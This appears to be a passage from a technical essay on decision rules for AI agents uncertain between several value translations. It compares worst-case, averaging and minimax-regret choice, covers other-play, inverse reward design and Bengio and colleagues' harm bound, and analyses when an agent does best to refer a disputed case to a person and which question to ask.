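If each factor lies between 0.7 and 1.4, the left side is at least 7.7 and the right side at most 5.6, so A wins whatever the exact scales are. If the factors can lie between 0.5 and 2, the left side can be as low as 5.5 and the right side as high as 8, so the totals no longer determine whether A wins.

The worst-case rule avoids weights but can be far too cautious. It would still choose B if A's value under φ₁ rose from 10 to 1,000. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) gives an extreme example, in which a policy maker chooses between a new policy and the status quo using data that may not reveal which is better even in an unlimited sample. The worst-case rule keeps the status quo regardless of the data. Unanimity does no better in this setting, because when it is applied to whole procedures for turning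 data into a choice, it excludes none of them.

The worst case also depends heavily on the cutoff for near-optimality. Suppose that a slightly larger ε admits a fourth translation, which assigns A, B and C values of 5, −1 and 2. Their minimums are now 0, −1 and 2, so the rule picks C, even though B had a higher value than C under every earlier translation.

Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, prefers minimax regret for such choices, because a plan with a small maximum regret is close to the best available plan in every case. The usual objection is that the choice can depend on an option that nobody takes. If we add a plan D, worth 0, 0 and 12, the best value under φ₃ rises from 4 to 12, and the largest regrets become 12 for A, 8 for B, 9 for C and 10 for D. The rule switches from A to B because D raises A's regret under φ₃. This is defensible, since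 an agent that could have had 12 loses more by ending with 0, but it means the list of plans needs as much care as the values.

If the agent faces many separate cases of the same kind, Manski's work offers a better option than either A or B, which is to use both. Let M_A be the most by which A can beat B, here 6, and M_B the most by which B can beat A, here 4. The share of cases that should get B is

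M_B / (M_A + M_B) = 4/10 = 0.4

The average regret per case is then 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 under φ₁, 0.4 × 5 = 2 under φ₂, and 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 under φ₃, so the maximum falls from 4 to 2.4. For a single decision, the agent would have to draw lots and would still end up with all of A or all of B.

Manski reports that randomising is controversial when the cases are people. Everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, but people in identical situations end up with different ones. Montiel Olea and colleagues point out that when the data leave enough uncertainty, infinitely many rules tie for the lowest maximum regret. All of these rules sometimes randomise, and they can recommend different policies for the same data. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest choosing the rule that randomises least often.

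### Choosing what no relabelling can disturb

Giving the translations equal weight is easier to justify when they differ only by an automorphism, because the models provide no reason to prefer one. The agent can then look for an option that has the same value under all of them.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They score only if they pull the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. The nine have no labels, so players who want the full point can only pick one of them at random. Two such players match with probability 1/9 and score about 0.11 on average. If both instead pull the tenth lever, they score 0.9.

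The standard training method, self-play, leads agents to the wrong lever. An agent that practises with itself settles on one of the nine and earns 1.0 in training, but it fails with a partner that has settled on another. Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, chooses a policy that maximises

average over relabellings α of J(π¹, α(π²))

where J is the expected total reward and π¹ and π² are the two players' policies. In training, each agent sees its own randomly relabelled copy of the game, so a habit such as "always pull the third lever" earns nothing reliable. Agents trained this way pulled the 0.9 lever, both in training and with new partners.

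Value transfer can produce the same numbers. Suppose that the models treat nine new states as interchangeable, and that the old value function gives 1 to one of their nine old counterparts and 0 to the rest. A tenth state is worth 0.9 under every translation. Going to one of the nine has an average value of 1/9, a worst-case value of 0 and a maximum regret of 1. Going to the tenth state has a maximum regret of 0.1, so it is the better choice by average, worst case and regret. Only a rule that requires all translations to agree leaves the choice undecided, because each of the nine is worth 1 under some translation.

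The option whose value is the same under every good translation isn't always the best choice. Suppose an agent in a five-cell corridor can't tell left from right, and its old values are 0 at the left end, 4 in the middle and 6 at the right end. Either end is worth 3 on average, so the middle is the better choice. If the middle were worth only 2, the average would favour an end. The worst case would still favour the middle, and so would minimising the maximum regret, which would be 4 for the middle and 6 for an end.

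Other-play works only if the designer already knows the symmetries. *OvercookedV2* (2025), which applies other-play to a cooperative cooking game, notes that the symmetries differ between kitchen layouts, so no single list covers the game. Analysts of translations have the same difficulty, and the searches for disagreeing pairs are one way to find symmetries they missed.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) shows, with a two-stage version of the lever game, that other-play can also have several incompatible optimal solutions. Partners who trained separately then need an agreed way to break the tie. This limitation matters less here because an agent that acts alone has no partner to match, so it can take any of the best options.

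### Agents that plan with a set of hypotheses

In several proposals for safer AI, agents act on many hypotheses at once. These proposals show what these decision rules would do inside an agent, though they don't involve translating between ontologies.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted. The method assigns a probability to each possible true reward, based on how sensible the written function would have been in the training environment if that reward were the true one. Suppose a designer scored grass and dirt for a robot that later encounters ice. The written function isn't reliable evidence about the value of ice, so many different values remain probable.

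Averaging over these rewards is equivalent to planning with the mean reward, which throws away the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore plan for the worst case among the probable rewards. One can take the minimum over a whole path or separately at each step, and the difference can be large. Consider a path of two steps:

| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 5 | 0 |
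| Second step | 0 | 5 |
| Whole path | 5 | 5 |

The path has a value of 5 under either reward, but taking the minimum at each step gives 0 + 0 = 0. An agent with a set of translations should likewise evaluate the whole plan under each translation before comparing the results. Otherwise, it will reject plans that are acceptable under every translation. Unlike an average, the worst case also depends on how the designer encodes the features. One remedy is to measure each reward against a baseline, though with translations, U already fixes the zero point.

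*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies the worst-case rule to an idealised agent that learns a model of its world. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under the least favourable of its plausible models. A single parameter sets how many models count as plausible, much as ε does for translations. Given an assumption about the models it considers, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before, and its designers needn't list the events they fear. Pessimism also discourages exploration, so the agent can hand control to a mentor, possibly a person. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often.

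Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, try to bound the probability that a proposed action causes harm. They assume a list of theories about the world, one of which, τ\*, is true. Let P(i\*) be the probability of the true theory before any data, and δ a small chance of failure. Their first result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at all times for every action x:

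P(harm | τ\*, x) ≤ maxᵢ P(i | data) · P(harm | τᵢ, x) / (δ · P(i\*))

The proof uses the fact that data rarely count heavily against a true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the probability of the true theory i\* never falls below δ times its starting value, so the ratio P(i\* | data) / (δ · P(i\*)) is at least 1. Multiplying the true chance of harm by this ratio therefore cannot lower it. If we multiply each theory's chance of harm by its own ratio, the largest product is at least the true chance of harm, and we can find it without knowing which theory is true.

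This bound can be useless, because it can exceed 1 and no probability does. If δ is 0.05 and P(i\*) is 0.1, the denominator is 0.005, so a leading theory with a probability of 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of harm gives a bound of 1.98.

A second, more practical result uses the set of theories whose current probability is at least α, for some α below δ · P(i\*). With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays in this set, so the true chance of harm is no higher than the highest estimate in the set.

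In the same example, suppose that a rival theory has the remaining probability of 0.01 and implies a 30 per cent chance of harm. The average estimate is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 30, or about 1.3 per cent. The rival's probability is above the 0.005 cut-off, so the cautious estimate is 30 per cent. A safety check that blocked anything above 5 per cent would allow the action under the average estimate but block it under the cautious one.

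To choose the cut-off, someone has to judge how probable the true theory was at the start. The guarantee fails if the true theory was not on the list, just as translations can all agree and still be wrong if the correct one is not among them.

All agents of this kind face a further difficulty, because no data can distinguish two translations related by a perfect symmetry. If the two started with equal probabilities, both would stay in Bengio and colleagues' set for as long as either did, and the safety check would keep blocking anything that is harmful under either translation. The agent would be safe in the sense of the theorem, but no amount of observation would make it less restrictive.

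### When is it worth asking a person?

Someone who knows what the values were meant to protect can often settle a conflict that the models don't resolve. Asking that person takes time and effort, so it makes sense to treat asking as another plan. Suppose that asking reveals which translation is right but subtracts k points from the outcome. The agent can then choose the best plan for that translation, so asking is worth 10 − k, 9 − k and 4 − k under the three translations.

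Asking has an average value of 7.67 − k, against 6.33 for A, so an averaging agent should ask if k, the points lost by asking, is below 1.33. Under minimax regret, asking has a regret of k in every case and A has a maximum regret of 4, so asking is better if k is below 4, or below 2.4 if the agent can split its cases between A and B. A worst-case agent would not ask if k is above zero. Its guaranteed value would fall from 4 to 4 − k, because the answer might be the third translation, for which it had already chosen the best plan.

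This seems a strong reason not to give an agent the worst-case rule alone. A simple correction, based on Bewley's inertia, is to make referral to a person the status quo. The agent then acts on its own only if some plan is better than referral under every near-optimal translation. Otherwise, it asks the person instead of choosing arbitrarily.

Referring every disputed case could overwhelm the people who have to answer, since a targeted search like Marx and colleagues' can find conflicts in almost half of all cases. Many conflicts probably matter little, as with the reward models that chose different answers but still scored each other's choices well. Referring only cases where the possible regret exceeds a limit would screen these out. For example, if two plans are worth 5.0 and 5.1 under one translation and 5.1 and 5.0 under another, a wrong choice loses at most 0.1, so the agent can pick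 either.

The people also need information that the agent's translations don't already share. In the diamond vault example, a guard who sees the same misleading footage as the reporter will give the same wrong answer, so referring the question to the guard helps only if the guard can open the vault.

### Which question separates the translations?

A person usually can't say which of three matrices is correct, but can judge an example. The analyst therefore looks for a state on which the disagreeing translations give different verdicts, and asks about that state. Suppose that three states are available, and that each translation predicts the answer to "is this harmful?":

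| State | φ₁ | φ₂ | φ₃ | Information | Gain in average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 bits | 0 |
| s | Yes | No | No | 0.92 bits | 0 |
| t | Yes | Yes | No | 0.92 bits | 1.33 |

Asking about r would not help, because all three translations predict the same answer. With equal weights on the translations, s and t are equally informative, since each separates one translation from the other two. But the answer about s cannot change the plan. If the answer is "yes", only φ₁ remains, and A is best under it. If the answer is "no", φ₂ and φ₃ remain, and A is still the choice because it averages 4.5 under them while B averages 4.

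The answer about t does change the plan. A "yes" leaves φ₁ and φ₂, so the agent chooses A, while a "no" leaves only φ₃, so it chooses B. The average value rises from 6.33 to 7.67, the same increase the agent would get from learning the right translation. The best question is the one most likely to improve the decision, even if another might reveal more about the translation.

Asking about t is also better under minimax regret, which needs no weights. If the agent asks about s and the answer is "no", its best choice is still A, and its maximum regret is still 4. If it asks about t, it can choose a plan with no regret whatever the answer.

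Mistaken answers reduce the gain. If the person judges t correctly 90 per cent of the time, the average value is 7.17 and the question is worth 0.83 points instead of 1.33. The agent should give the rejected translations less weight but keep them in the set, in case a later answer contradicts the first.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines questions of this kind with the cautious planning of inverse reward design. The agent avoids actions whose reward is uncertain while its designer's answers narrow down the possible rewards. An agent with several translations could likewise take B while it waits for the answer about t.

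Trying out the plans helps only if someone judges the results or if the trial reveals something about the models. Manski points out that a planner who gives different treatments to different people can learn from their outcomes which treatment works better and adjust the shares in the next period. This works because the planner can measure welfare. In value transfer, an agent that tries A sees which state results, but it still needs a translation to judge how good that state is.

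When the ambiguity comes from missing data, the analyst can collect more of the data that the verdict depends on. In the earlier linear example, 400 pairs did not settle the sign of the state (0.5, 1) because the second feature was typically only 0.1 in the data.

If we add 16 paired examples in which the second feature is 1 and the first is 0, and the estimate stays at 0.5, the 95 per cent interval for the state's score shrinks to between 0.06 and 0.94, which settles the sign. We would need about 1,600 ordinary examples to narrow it as much, because each carries a hundredth as much information about the second feature (0.1² against 1²). For the language directions that Chen and colleagues carried between models, the equivalent would be to add Latvian and Hungarian text to the data used to fit the map. More English text would probably help little with either language.
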